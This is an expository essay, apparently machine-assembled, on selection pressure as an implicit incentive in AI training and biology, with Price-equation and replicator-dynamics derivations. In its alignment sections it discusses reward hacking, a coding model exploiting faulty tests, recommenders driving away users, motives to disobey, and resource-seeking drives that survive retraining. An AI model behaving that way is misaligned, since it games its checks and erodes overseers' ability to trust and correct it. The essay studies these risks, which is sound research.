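# Selection pressure as an implicit incentive: which parts of a learning or evolving system are selected, and for what

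## The claim, and the terms needed to state it

A selection pressure is anything in a process that makes some variants more likely than others to survive, multiply or gain influence. Biologists use the term for the effects of predators, climate and rivals on living populations. Artificial intelligence researchers have borrowed it for training, in which an algorithm keeps or strengthens some parts of a program and lets others weaken. Some argue that such a pressure amounts to an incentive nobody wrote down, and that the parts that survive end up with something like goals of their own.

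Imagine a software team whose service consists of a few dozen small routines. The team says it wants reliable software. The service logs which routines run during each job. Each month the team counts how often each routine appears in the logs of successful jobs, copies the most frequent ones into new parts of the service and deletes the least frequent. One routine repairs damaged records, but few jobs need it. Another does no work, but it starts whenever a job is nearly done, so it appears in the log of almost every successful job. After a few months, idle routines fill the service and the repair routine is gone, without anyone or anything planning it.

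Something close to this happened in early AI research. Demski (2019), in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, describes learning classifier systems, which John Holland began to study in the 1970s. In these systems, many small rules worked on a problem together, and each rule's influence depended on how much of an internal currency it had. Rules that produced good output earned money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated them. Some rules became parasites, which activated useful rules and collected a share of the money but contributed nothing. The general difficulty is *credit assignment*, the division of praise or blame for a result among the components that produced it. When the method for assigning credit has a flaw, components that benefit from the flaw gain influence.

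### The argument

In general form the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A system has components that differ in what they do.
2. Some process copies, keeps or strengthens those components at different rates, and the rates depend on something about the components or their effects.
3. A component that the process has copied, kept or strengthened goes on behaving much as it did before.
4. Components that do well by whatever sets the rates therefore come to make up more of the system, or to have more say in what it does, even if the designer wanted something else.
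5. After enough rounds, most components are in the system because they, or the components they descend from, did well in that way.
6. Conclusion: the components have *de facto goals*. Each behaves as if it sought the outcome that earned it its place, and that outcome depends on which entity the process favours and by what criterion.

A *selection process* treats components unequally, and its *selection criterion* is whatever actually sets the rates. The *stated objective* is what the designer says the system is for. In the software team's case, the stated objective is reliability, but the criterion is presence in the logs of successful jobs. The idle routine meets that criterion without contributing to reliability. Its advantage is an *implicit incentive*, meaning that the process rewards a behaviour nobody specified as wanted.

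The argument does not imply that the favoured behaviour is selfish or harmful. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets a minimal definition of natural selection, but they compare it to domestication, because people with foresight do the choosing and may choose for docility. That is a good reason not to assume that AI systems will behave like wild animals. The argument still holds, though, because breeders can also select for something other than what they intend.

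### What selection requires, and what it acts on

The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out the standard conditions for evolution by natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970). A population evolves while three conditions hold: individuals differ (variation); the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness); and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea.

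The conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it can be cultural or genetic. They also don't require competition for a scarce resource. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and if one divides faster, its share still rises. Heredity is the condition an engineer could most easily break. If the software team rewrote every surviving routine from scratch each month, a routine's past credit would predict nothing about its replacement, and the idle routines would never accumulate.

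The conditions are not tied to any particular scale, so they can hold at several scales at once, and the results can conflict. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal hereditary particle suppresses the normal one inside the organism. A mould with only the abnormal kind dies, so selection among moulds works against the abnormal particle even though selection among particles favours it. The *level of selection* is the scale at which such differences in success arise (part, individual or group), and the *unit of selection* is the entity that selection favours or disfavours.

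Biologists and philosophers have meant several things by "unit of selection", and Elisabeth Lloyd's *Units and Levels of Selection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) separates four questions they ask about it. The argument needs only two roles. A *replicator* is an entity whose structure is passed on in copies. An *interactor* is an entity that interacts as a whole with its environment, so that its success determines which replicators multiply. When a fast deer escapes a wolf, the deer is the interactor and its genes are the replicators. In the software case, the interactor is the running routine, which earns the credit, and the replicator is its source code, which the team copies.

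Holland's successors had to choose a unit of selection, and their choice changed which behaviour was rewarded. One school, which Demski calls Michigan style, continued to credit single rules. The Pittsburgh school scored whole sets of rules, so the rules in a set survived or were discarded together. Under the Pittsburgh scheme, a parasitic rule gains nothing by taking money from its neighbours, because it survives only if they do. It can still persist in a good set if it does little harm. Scoring whole sets also gives coarser information, because the score doesn't show which rule deserved the credit.

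### Copying a component and strengthening it in place

Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights are usually set by *gradient descent*, which works out how the network's error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η is a small step size. Demski regards backpropagation, which computes these slopes from the output backwards, as the correct way to do what Holland's currency was meant to do. A weight with no effect on the error has a slope of zero and is not adjusted, so the idle routine's trick would not work here.

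*Reinforcement learning* uses weaker feedback. The learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did before high rewards. Policy gradient methods, one family of these algorithms, credit every action that preceded a reward, including the useless ones. The undeserved credit averages out if the learner encounters the same kinds of situations often enough.

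A third arrangement trains a *population of learners* side by side and selects among them by results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes population-based training, in which each learner trains for a set interval. The algorithm then replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, including their weights and settings, and randomly alters the settings. Training each learner is the *inner loop*, and selecting among learners is the *outer loop*.

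The outer loop copies whole learners, so one that reaches the top fifth by a single good trick passes on all its other habits too. Gradient descent works within a single network, where nothing reproduces, and a pattern of behaviour is selected when it comes to affect more of what the network does. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, define selection as this gain in influence. Their example is a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab rubbish when it sees some. If grabbing rubbish brings reward, training strengthens the circuit in place.

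People dispute whether that counts as selection. In the comments on *Optimisation*, an essay that classes gradient descent as a selective process, one reader objects that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no culling and no competition. Another replies that one can picture it as choosing among all the small steps open to it. A broader definition from the behavioural scientist William Baum avoids this dispute. In *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, he says that selection occurs whenever some variants recur more than others, and that copying is only one kind of recurrence. *A general account of selection* (Hull, Langman and Glenn, 2001) acknowledges that a definition wide enough for genes, immune cells and learning may end up excluding nothing. The definition used in the argument, however, excludes cases where components spread by luck alone or all gain equally. No criterion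 is at work in those cases, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Evidence about copying also doesn't automatically apply to strengthening in place, because free-riders fare differently under the two.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

A selection criterion can favour a behaviour that no learner ever shows. Krueger and colleagues supply the terms for describing this, using the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. The system can raise its score by getting better at prediction or by changing who its users are. Inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away and leave an audience whose clicks are easier to predict. The designers wanted the system to get better at prediction, but gains from either method count equally towards the score.

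An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. For example, a recommender scored on predicting clicks has an incentive to drive away the types of user that are harder to predict. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. If a recommender's training uses only the error on the current click, later changes in its audience don't affect that training, so the incentive stays hidden. These changes do affect an outer loop that compares recommenders after a longer interval, because a recommender that has lost its hard-to-predict users then scores higher. Krueger and colleagues tested this by adding outer loops to simple learners. The incentive is *pursued* if the learner performs the behaviour. A learner may not pursue a revealed incentive, because working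 out which stories repel which users may be too hard, or because there may be an easier way to raise its score.

So a change of training method can bring out a behaviour even though the score stays the same. Experimenters could also mistake a learner that is too small, too briefly trained or unlucky for one that is insensitive to an incentive, since neither may exploit it. Selection can only act on variation that occurs, and Mallen and Shlegeris make a related point about reward hacking, which is earning a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. They think many models finish reinforcement learning without some hacks that would have raised their scores, because the models never happened to try them.

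### How the idea entered writing on alignment

The argument reached alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems act as their designers intend, partly through Richard Ngo's sequence of posts *Shaping safer goals*, which Ngo labelled speculative brainstorming. The opening post, *Multi-agent safety* (Ngo, 2020), considered agents that train together in a rich simulated world and earn reward for, say, gathering food. To gather more than their rivals, they might invent ways of communicating or form coalitions. Ngo predicted that their most intelligent behaviour would not come directly from the reward function, since much of the selection pressure would come from the other agents. An agent might also acquire a lasting drive to amass resources, because doing so had helped in almost every situation, and keep that drive when developers later retrained it for a job in which they didn't want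 it. Ngo supported these ideas largely by analogy with human evolution. Later posts discussed selection for obedience and the modules that may form inside a trained system.

Mallen and Shlegeris apply the same reasoning to patterns within one AI. Their principle is that we should expect patterns whose behaviour causes those same patterns to gain influence. Applying it means asking what a pattern would make the AI do in training, and how much those actions would help the pattern survive into deployment, when people use the finished system. If disobeying an instruction sometimes earns more reward, training puts the motive to obey at a disadvantage. They describe their post as mostly a repackaging of older ideas, and they treat selection as one factor among several, along with what the model learned before reinforcement learning began and how simple a motive is.

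### Three strengths of the conclusion

The phrase "de facto goal" is vague, because "behaves as if it sought" can express any of three claims, each stronger than the last. Each kind of evidence, from algebra to field observation, has to be judged by which of these claims it supports.

The weakest claim is that a trait spreads. Establishing it requires a change in frequency or influence and some reason to think the trait caused the change. The software team's idle routines easily meet both requirements.

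A stronger claim is that the component has a function. On the etiological account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a thing's functions are those past effects that explain, through a history of selection, why the thing is there now. Claiming a function therefore requires historical evidence of which effect led to the component being kept and which effects merely accompanied it. The idle routine was kept because it appeared in logs, so that is its function. Awkwardly, the same is true of any useful routine that survives the team's monthly cull, because its usefulness helped it survive only by putting it in the logs of successful jobs. Selection at some level also does not guarantee that an adaptation has built up at that level. Lloyd treats the claim that an entity is an interactor as neutral on whether it has adaptations.

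The strongest claim is that the component pursues a goal, meaning that it adjusts its behaviour to bring the outcome about. The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions from behaviour shaped by selection, and holds that the selected kind tends to generalise poorly to new conditions and doesn't require intention. A hacker looking for a way into a secure system is guided by predictions, while bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic through selection. The two are often mixed, since selection can produce things that predict.

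Behaviour during training is often not enough to distinguish a function from a goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's post, focuses on this difficulty. Suppose that a coding model exploits faulty tests whenever it can. It may be pursuing the reward itself, or a much later outcome that requires it to score well enough to be deployed. Or it may have a patchwork of habits that happened to be rewarded. All three could produce identical behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" for a pattern that predicts what a system will do, without claiming that anything inside the system has the form of a desire.

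A change of circumstances would distinguish between the claims. If the team switched to a log format that didn't record the idle routine, the routine would still start up at the end of every job, uncredited, until the next cull removed it. A routine that came to be recorded in the new log by some other means would be much better evidence of a goal.

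## Mathematical results: how a copying rule changes a population

Arithmetic is enough to test the weakest of the three claims, that a trait spreads. If we know which components have the trait and how many copies each one leaves, we can calculate how common the trait will be in the next round. In the early 1970s George Price wrote this calculation as an equation that separates two sources of change: some components leave more copies than others, and copies can differ from their originals. The Price equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds for genes, rules, routines or anything else we can count.

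### The Price equation

Each component has a number z that measures the trait of interest. For an all-or-nothing trait, z is 1 if the component has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, so the mean of z is the share of components with the trait. A component makes up a fraction q of the population at the start (one-twentieth, if there are twenty) and leaves w copies, where w is its success. The population grows by a factor of w̄, the mean success, so the component's copies make up a fraction q′ = q·w/w̄ of the next round. The copies' z may differ from the original's by an amount Δz.

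The old mean is the sum of q·z over all components, and the new mean is the sum of q′·(z + Δz). Subtracting the old from the new and rearranging gives

Δz̄ = Σ (q′ − q)·z + Σ q′·Δz

The first sum holds the traits fixed and lets the shares change. The second holds the new shares fixed and lets the traits change. Replacing q′ with q·w/w̄ turns the first sum into the covariance of success and trait, divided by w̄, and the second into the mean of w·Δz, also divided by w̄. Multiplying through by w̄ gives the usual form:

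w̄·Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

The covariance is the *selection term*. It is positive when components with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and zero when the trait is unrelated to the number of copies. It is also zero when every component has the trait to the same degree, however useful the trait is. The second term, a mean over the original components, is the *transmission term*. It is zero when copying is perfect.

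Suppose four of the software team's ten routines are idle, and the team's cull leaves two copies of each idle routine and one of each working routine. Mean success is 1.4 and the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × (2 − 1) = 0.24. The idle share rises by 0.24/1.4, or 0.171, from 0.4 to 0.571. A direct count gives the same share, 8 idle routines out of 14. The calculation doesn't use the team's stated objective, because w is the number of copies each routine actually left.

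### Selection within and between groups

When components come in groups, the selection term splits in two. For groups of equal size, with W for a group's mean success and Z for its mean trait,

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + the average of the covariances inside the groups

The between-group part is positive if groups with more of the trait leave more copies per member. The within-group part is positive if, inside a typical group, members with more of the trait leave more copies than members with less. The two parts can have opposite signs.

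A hypothetical population has twenty components in two groups of ten. Some are helpers, whose work benefits every member of their group, including themselves. Each member's success is 1 + 2p, where p is the fraction of helpers in its group, minus 0.5 if the member is a helper. One group starts with eight helpers and the other with two.

| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
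| Helpers at the start | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Success of a helper | 2.1 | 0.9 | |
| Success of a non-helper | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Copies left by helpers | 16.8 | 1.8 | 18.6 |
| Copies left by all members | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| Share of helpers afterwards | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.531 |

The share of helpers falls within both groups, from 0.80 to 0.76 and from 0.20 to 0.14, but their overall share rises from 0.500 to 0.531 because the group with most of the helpers produces 22 of the 35 copies. The groups' mean successes are 2.2 and 1.3, which gives a between-group covariance of 0.135. The covariance within each group is −0.08. Dividing by the overall mean success of 1.75 gives +0.077 between groups and −0.046 within them.

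If each group instead has five helpers, a helper's success is 1.5 and a non-helper's is 2.0, so the share of helpers falls from 0.500 to 0.429. The cost and benefit of helping, the copying rule and the mean success of 1.75 are all unchanged. Only the mix of components in each group is different, and that reverses which behaviour spreads. So an engineer can't tell from the copying rule alone what a system rewards.

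In either arrangement, a helper would leave more copies if it stopped helping. It would gain 0.5 by not helping and lose 0.2 because its group's p would drop by 0.1. Helpers nevertheless spread in the first arrangement.

The advantage may not last, either. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that the Price equation tracks only mean values, so it can't predict later generations without the full distribution of traits. In the example, if the two groups never mix, the overall share of helpers rises for two more rounds to 0.578 and then starts to fall, because by then the first group makes up most of the population and helpers are losing share inside it. If the components instead reshuffle at random after every round, helping declines on average from the start. Helpers can keep their advantage only if something keeps restoring the differences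 between groups.

The copying rule also affects the result. If the engineer allots exactly ten copies to each of the original groups, with eight and two helpers, and divides them among the members in proportion to their success, the first group gets no extra copies for its higher output, and the helpers' share falls to 0.451. If the engineer instead gives every member its group's mean success, 2.2 or 1.3 copies each, helpers no longer lose share within their groups, and their overall share rises to 0.577. The Pittsburgh school made a similar choice by scoring whole sets of rules, as did breeders who selected whole cages in experiments on hens. Theorems about shared reward for network parts start from the same idea.

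### A single learner as a population of actions

Under perfect copying, the Price equation takes a simple form for the trait "belongs to type a". If p(a) is the share of that type, the covariance is p(a)·(w(a) − w̄). When rounds are short and each one changes little, the result is the *replicator equation*:

dp(a)/dt = p(a)·(u(a) − ū)

Here u(a) is the payoff to type a and ū is the average payoff. A type's share of the population grows if its payoff is above average, and the growth is proportional to the share it already has. The equation is the central tool of evolutionary game theory, which studies populations where the payoff to each type depends on what the others do.

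A learner that copies nothing can follow the same equation. In *Cross learning*, one of the simplest reinforcement rules, the learner picks each action a with probability p(a). After receiving a reward r between 0 and 1 for action a, it raises p(a) by α·r·(1 − p(a)), where α is a small step size, and lowers the probability of every other action b by α·r·p(b).

To find the average change in p(a), weigh each possible event by its chance. With probability p(a) the learner takes a, and p(a) rises by α·r(a)·(1 − p(a)). With probability p(b) it takes some other action b, and p(a) falls by α·r(b)·p(a). Adding these up gives

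average change in p(a) = α·p(a)·(r(a) − r̄)

where r̄ is the learner's mean reward. This is the replicator equation again, with probabilities in place of shares and rewards in place of payoffs.

For example, suppose p(a) is 0.3, a gives a reward of 0.8, the only alternative, b, gives 0.4, and α is 0.1. The mean reward is 0.52, so the formula predicts an average rise in p(a) of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.0084. Averaging over the learner's two choices gives the same result. Choosing a, which happens 30% of the time, raises p(a) by 0.056, and choosing b, which happens 70% of the time, lowers it by 0.012, so the average change is 0.3 × 0.056 − 0.7 × 0.012 = 0.0084.

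For a given set of rewards, the learning process matches the replicator equation exactly on average at any step size, but a whole course of learning matches it only in a limit. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that the learning process converges to the replicator equation in continuous time. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, states the theorem for a step size that shrinks towards zero and over any fixed, finite stretch of time.

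Over longer periods, a real learner can diverge from the replicator equation. In the example, p(a) falls 70% of the time even though a is the better action, and an unlucky run can push it so low that the learner hardly ever tries a again. The replicator equation, started from the same point with the same fixed rewards, always ends with a. Ianni (2011) notes that the Cross model fails to meet a basic expectation of a learning theory, that players eventually choose the equilibrium action.

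Exploration allows a rare action to become common again. In Q-learning, the learner estimates each action's value and usually chooses actions with higher estimates, but sometimes explores others. Garrido-Merchán gives the continuous-time limit for a version that updates all the estimates at once. This limit has a replicator term and a second term that pushes the action probabilities towards equality, much as mutation keeps reintroducing rare types. The formula is an approximation for ordinary Q-learning, which updates only the estimate for the action taken. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) extends this line of work to games in which actions also change the environment.

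A population or learner that follows the replicator equation does not necessarily become more successful. Garrido-Merchán works through the game of hawk and dove, in which two animals contest a prize worth 2. Two doves share it and get 1 each. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove. Two hawks fight, and because an injury subtracts 4, each gets −1 on average. The population settles at half hawks and half doves with an average payoff of 0.5, half of what an all-dove population would get. In rock-paper-scissors, the shares of the three strategies cycle forever while the average payoff stays at zero, so a graph of average reward would look like that of a learner that had finished learning.

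### Multiplicative weights and policy gradients

*Multiplicative weights*, or Hedge, keeps a weight for each action and chooses actions in proportion to their weights. After each round it multiplies every weight by e^(η·u), where u is the reward that action would have given and η is a step size. Each step is therefore exactly a round of perfect copying with success w = e^(η·u). In the two-action example, with η at 0.1, p(a) rises by 0.0085, compared with an average of 0.0084 under Cross learning. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) gives the corresponding result in continuous time, where the rule becomes the replicator equation. Unlike Cross learning, multiplicative weights requires the reward for every action, including those the learner didn't take.

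Policy gradient methods, which train many modern systems, match the replicator equation less closely. In the standard version, each action a has a score, and its probability p(a) is proportional to e raised to that score. The gradient of expected reward with respect to the score is p(a)·(u(a) − ū), where u(a) is the action's expected reward and ū is the average over all actions, weighted by their probabilities. The policy would follow the replicator equation if the score changed by u(a) − ū alone. The extra factor p(a) slows learning about rare actions.

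The size of the effect depends on how rare the action is. With payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4 and p(a) = 0.3, the replicator equation changes p(a) at a rate of 0.084 and the policy gradient at 0.035. At p(a) = 0.01, the replicator equation is about fifty times faster. With three actions, the two rules can even move an action's probability in opposite directions. If the payoffs are 1, 0.9 and 0 and the probabilities are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, the best action's probability rises under the replicator equation. Under the exact policy gradient it falls a little at first, because the second-best action has a much larger probability and its score rises faster.

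Hennes and colleagues tested what this means when rewards change. Their learner played matching pennies, which it wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The researchers measured regret, the gap between what the learner earned and what the best single action would have earned over the whole game. Under multiplicative weights, regret stayed almost constant however long the game was. Under policy gradient, regret grew with the length of the game, and it grew in direct proportion to that length when they added a third action that forfeited the round. A behaviour that policy gradient training has made rare can therefore take much longer to return than the replicator equation predicts.

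Their remedy, neural replicator dynamics, drops the extra factor. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) describes a drawback. A learner that sees the result of only one sampled action has to divide by that action's probability to correct for the sampling. In the policy gradient, this division cancels the extra factor, but in neural replicator dynamics the division remains and makes the updates noisier.

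Some conclusions hold despite these differences. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) extends basic properties of the replicator equation to a wide class of reinforcement rules. Under all of them, a strategy that always does worse than some alternative dies out. This supports the claim that reinforcement removes strategies that do badly, but the speed and short-term direction of change depend on the rule.

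### Frank's account of learning algorithms

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the fact that a covariance equals a slope multiplied by a variance. The slope is how much success rises, across the population, for each extra unit of the trait. The variance is how much the trait differs between members. So the population's average trait changes quickly when the trait strongly affects success and members differ widely in it.

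Frank then lets the population narrow until it is a single point, a single list of settings such as the weights of one neural network. The slope becomes the gradient of performance. The variance, which has shrunk away, gives way to some other quantity that scales the step. The general form is

Δθ = M·f + b + ξ

where θ is the list of settings, f is the force (usually the gradient), M is the scaling, b is bias and ξ is random noise. In plain gradient descent M is just the step size. Newton's method uses the curvature of the performance surface for M, so that steps are longer where the surface is straight. The popular optimiser Adam adds momentum, a push from earlier steps, which goes into b. Natural selection fits as well, with the population's own variances and covariances as M.

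Frank calls the law "not an empirical hypothesis" and at its core a matter of notation. One can write any change in this form by putting all of it into b, so an algorithm's fit to the law is no evidence that training a network resembles evolution in other ways. The law is useful for locating differences between algorithms, and the most important difference for this argument is in M. A population can't move in a direction in which its members don't vary, however much it would gain, and strong selection uses up the variation it depends on. Someone training a single network chooses M, so the weights can move in a direction that no existing copy has tried. Gradient descent can therefore sometimes reach a behaviour that selection among copies couldn't favour until some copy varied in that direction.

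The law also concerns a whole list of settings and the performance of the whole system. It does not show that a particular circuit or module is what gets selected, so evidence for that has to come from looking inside trained networks.

### Why a covariance is not a cause or a goal

Waves on a beach carry off small stones and leave large ones. Size covaries with staying on the beach, so the mean size of the stones rises exactly as the Price equation requires. The equation applies even though the stones have no goals, because it uses only a trait and a count. A positive selection term is therefore no evidence that anything pursues a goal.

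It isn't evidence of a cause either. Okasha and Otsuka point out in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that a trait and success can go together because some third thing produces both. Suppose every helper in the worked example also has a green label in its source code. The label then has the same covariance with success as helping does, and it spreads just as fast. Philosophers of biology say there is selection *of* the label but selection *for* helping. To tell them apart, someone has to remove the label from a few helpers and see whether they still leave as many copies. The etiological account of function requires knowing which trait caused the success.

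Okasha and Otsuka also distinguish describing a change from predicting one. The equation is always exact because it redescribes a change that has already happened, and nobody can fill in its terms before counting the copies. Predicting a change requires a model of what makes components succeed and the assumption that those causes will stay the same.

When a population's change is split into between-group and within-group parts, the between-group part can be positive even if groups have no effect on anyone's success. Suppose that fast components leave two copies and slow ones leave one, whichever group they are in. One group of ten has eight fast components, and another group of ten has two. Mean success is 1.8 in the first group and 1.2 in the second, so the between-group part accounts for 36% of the total change, although the first group does better only because it has more fast members.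 Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, discusses the same problem through an example by the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which an organism's success depends only on its own height. Okasha adds that the formula would work just as well if an investigator drew the group boundaries arbitrarily.

*Contextual analysis*, a method that biologists took from the social sciences, avoids this mistake. It treats a group's average as one more property of each member and fits a regression:

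w = β₁·z + β₂·Z + error

β₂ measures how much a component's success would differ in a group with a higher average Z, if its own trait stayed the same. Group selection requires β₂ to be something other than zero. In the case of the fast components β₂ is zero, so the method correctly finds no group selection.

For the helpers, both methods give a total rise of 0.031 but divide it differently. Contextual analysis, with β₁ = −0.5 and β₂ = 2, assigns −0.071 to individuals and +0.103 to groups, while the Price split assigned −0.046 and +0.077. An advantage of contextual analysis is that its individual part, −0.071, is exactly how far the share of helpers falls when both groups start at p = 0.5. Only the group part differs between the two arrangements, as one would expect when helping lowers a helper's own fitness by the same amount in both.

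A problem with contextual analysis is that it can attribute change to group selection under *soft selection*, in which every group leaves the same number of copies, as with the quota of ten copies per group. Okasha's example has fifty organisms, large and small, in five groups of ten. Each group leaves twenty offspring, but large members produce more of them than small members do, so small organisms fall from 50% of the population to 29%. The Price split assigns the entire change of −0.21 to selection within groups, because the groups are equally successful. Contextual analysis divides it into −0.35 for individuals and +0.14 for groups, because an organism of either size leaves more offspring when more of its neighbours are small.

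Okasha judged in 2004 that contextual analysis was the better method on balance, but conceded he had no decisive argument. Bourrat (2016) reports that Okasha's later book favoured the Price approach for soft selection, and argues that neither method separates the causes properly in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that neither method applies to every case. For the helpers and the fast components, the contextual result is easier to defend because it reflects what would happen to a component if it changed groups. The amount of change attributed to group selection depends on the method, so anyone who reports that amount should name the method used.

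### When copies are edited or retrained

The results so far assume perfect copying. This is unusual in engineered systems, because people edit code and train models further after copying them. The transmission term accounts for these changes, and it can outweigh selection.

In the earlier example of groups with eight and two helpers, selection alone would raise the share of helpers to 0.531. If a later edit removes the helping behaviour from one in ten of the helpers' copies, the share ends at 0.478 instead, so helping declines even though the copying rule favours it. Removing the behaviour from 6% of the helpers' copies would be enough to cancel the effect of selection. Rewriting every copy from scratch would break Lewontin's heredity condition, and the transmission term would then, on average, cancel the whole gain.

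The term weights each component's change by that component's success. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains that a parent that reproduces little contributes little to the average bias in transmission. An engineer who wants to keep a parasitic habit from spreading should therefore edit the components with the most copies first. The same paper observes that selection and transmission often act in opposite directions and can balance, so a trait may hold steady even when both are strong. Someone who looked only at the trait's steady share might wrongly conclude that the system gave no incentive for it.

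Okasha and Otsuka show that the separate contributions of selection and editing needn't add up to the total change, so the two terms can't always be read as those contributions. In the example, the share changes by −0.022 in total. Without the edits it would have changed by +0.031, so the edits made a difference of −0.053. Without selection it would have changed by −0.050, so selection made a difference of +0.028. The two differences sum to −0.025 rather than −0.022, because helpers both leave more copies on average and lose their trait in editing, and each calculation includes that overlap. The overlap would be larger if reviewers paid most attention to the components with the most copies. Deleted components leave no copies to edit, so calculating the effect of selection also requires guessing what the edits would have done to them.

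Frank distinguishes two cases of what the next round of retraining inherits. In one, *heritable learning*, a learner passes on its trained state. Population-based training works like this, and any change that training makes to a learner's weights between selections goes into the transmission term. Selection (the outer loop) can favour a habit that training (the inner loop) keeps removing, or the reverse.

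In *nonheritable learning*, training affects how well a learner scores, but the next round gets only the learner's original starting point. Frank illustrates this with a simplified version of a 1987 model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each individual inherits a string of 20 bits, and only one string out of about a million succeeds. Without learning, selection cannot favour strings closer to the target, because all the unsuccessful strings score equally badly. With learning, each individual changes its bits at random for a period and scores better if it happens upon the target, but it still passes on the string it was born with. Strings that start close to the target find it more often and leave more copies, so the population moves towards the target even though no individual inherits anything learned. At first, selection spreads starting points from which the successful behaviour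 is easy to learn, and hardly any of the inherited strings already succeed.

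## The dispute in biology over what is selected

The Price equation works for whatever we decide to count, so we can't use it to choose between genes, animals and groups. Biologists have argued about that choice since the 1960s. Some of the argument was about facts, but much of it arose because people used "unit of selection" to mean different things.

### Group benefit and the case against it

In 1962 the British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that when food is scarce, many animals breed less than they could. An animal that limits its breeding leaves fewer offspring than a neighbour that doesn't, so selection among individuals should remove this restraint. Wynne-Edwards thought that selection among groups preserved it, because groups that bred without restraint would exhaust their food and die out.

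The American biologist George Williams answered in 1966 that a trait can help a group without having evolved for that reason. A herd of fast deer may lose fewer members to wolves, but selection among individual deer is enough to explain their speed. Williams wanted evidence that selection among groups had built up a feature before biologists called it a group adaptation. Without that evidence, he argued, they should assume the simplest kind of selection, between alternative versions of a gene. This view prevailed. David Sloan Wilson (2017), in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, recalls that authors in the 1960s almost had to declare that their work didn't rely on group selection.

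Lloyd used a case from Australia to show a weakness in Williams's rule. Australians released the myxoma virus to kill rabbits, and after some years the virus had become less deadly. Some biologists credited selection among individual viruses, and others credited selection among the groups of viruses inside each rabbit. Both kinds of model predicted a milder virus, so to choose between them, researchers needed to know whether a typical infection contained one strain or several. Nobody knew, and under Williams's rule biologists would accept the simpler account by default and have no reason to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Williams as later saying that Lloyd's analysis made more sense than any other he had seen.

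### Replicators, vehicles and interactors

Richard Dawkins extended Williams's view in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) retells the argument that only genes persist long enough to be units of selection. A gene can last for many generations as copies, whereas whole animals and groups are as temporary as clouds or dust storms. Dawkins coined the term "replicator" and called the body or group that houses replicators a *vehicle*. He thought the most important replicators were those that affect their own chances of spreading and can have an endless line of descendants. DNA in a hen's egg can have such a line, but DNA in a chicken's wing is a dead end, an example given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

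Stephen Jay Gould objected that selection acts on whole bodies and can't pick out individual genes inside them. Godfrey-Smith thinks Dawkins and Gould both accepted Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection but stressed different ones. Dawkins had a strict standard for heredity, and Gould insisted on a direct link to survival and reproduction.

In 1980 the philosopher David Hull kept "replicator" for Dawkins's part and introduced "interactor" for Gould's. The word "vehicle" had suggested a machine that genes drive, and it excluded cases in which a gene is itself the interactor, such as a gene whose own effects put it into more than half of an animal's sperm.

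Dawkins similarly wrote that the debate over groups and organisms was a factual one about where selection is most effective, while the argument for genes was about what "unit of selection" ought to mean. His argument was therefore consistent with evidence that some groups die out faster than others, and gave no reason to doubt that evidence.

### The return of group selection

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson based their revival of group selection in the 1990s on this distinction. They argued that genes are replicators whichever level selection acts on, so the fact that genes are replicators can't show that groups are never vehicles. They defined a group as a set of individuals that affect one another's success, even if the set lasts for only part of a lifetime. The two groups of helpers in the worked example above fit this definition.

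Some of the earlier pessimism about group selection also came from models that, until 1978, assumed migrants from every group mix in a common pool before founding new groups, which makes the new groups alike. Montgomery Slatkin and Michael Wade showed that if the founders of each new group come from a single old group, the groups stay more different and group selection can work under a much wider range of conditions.

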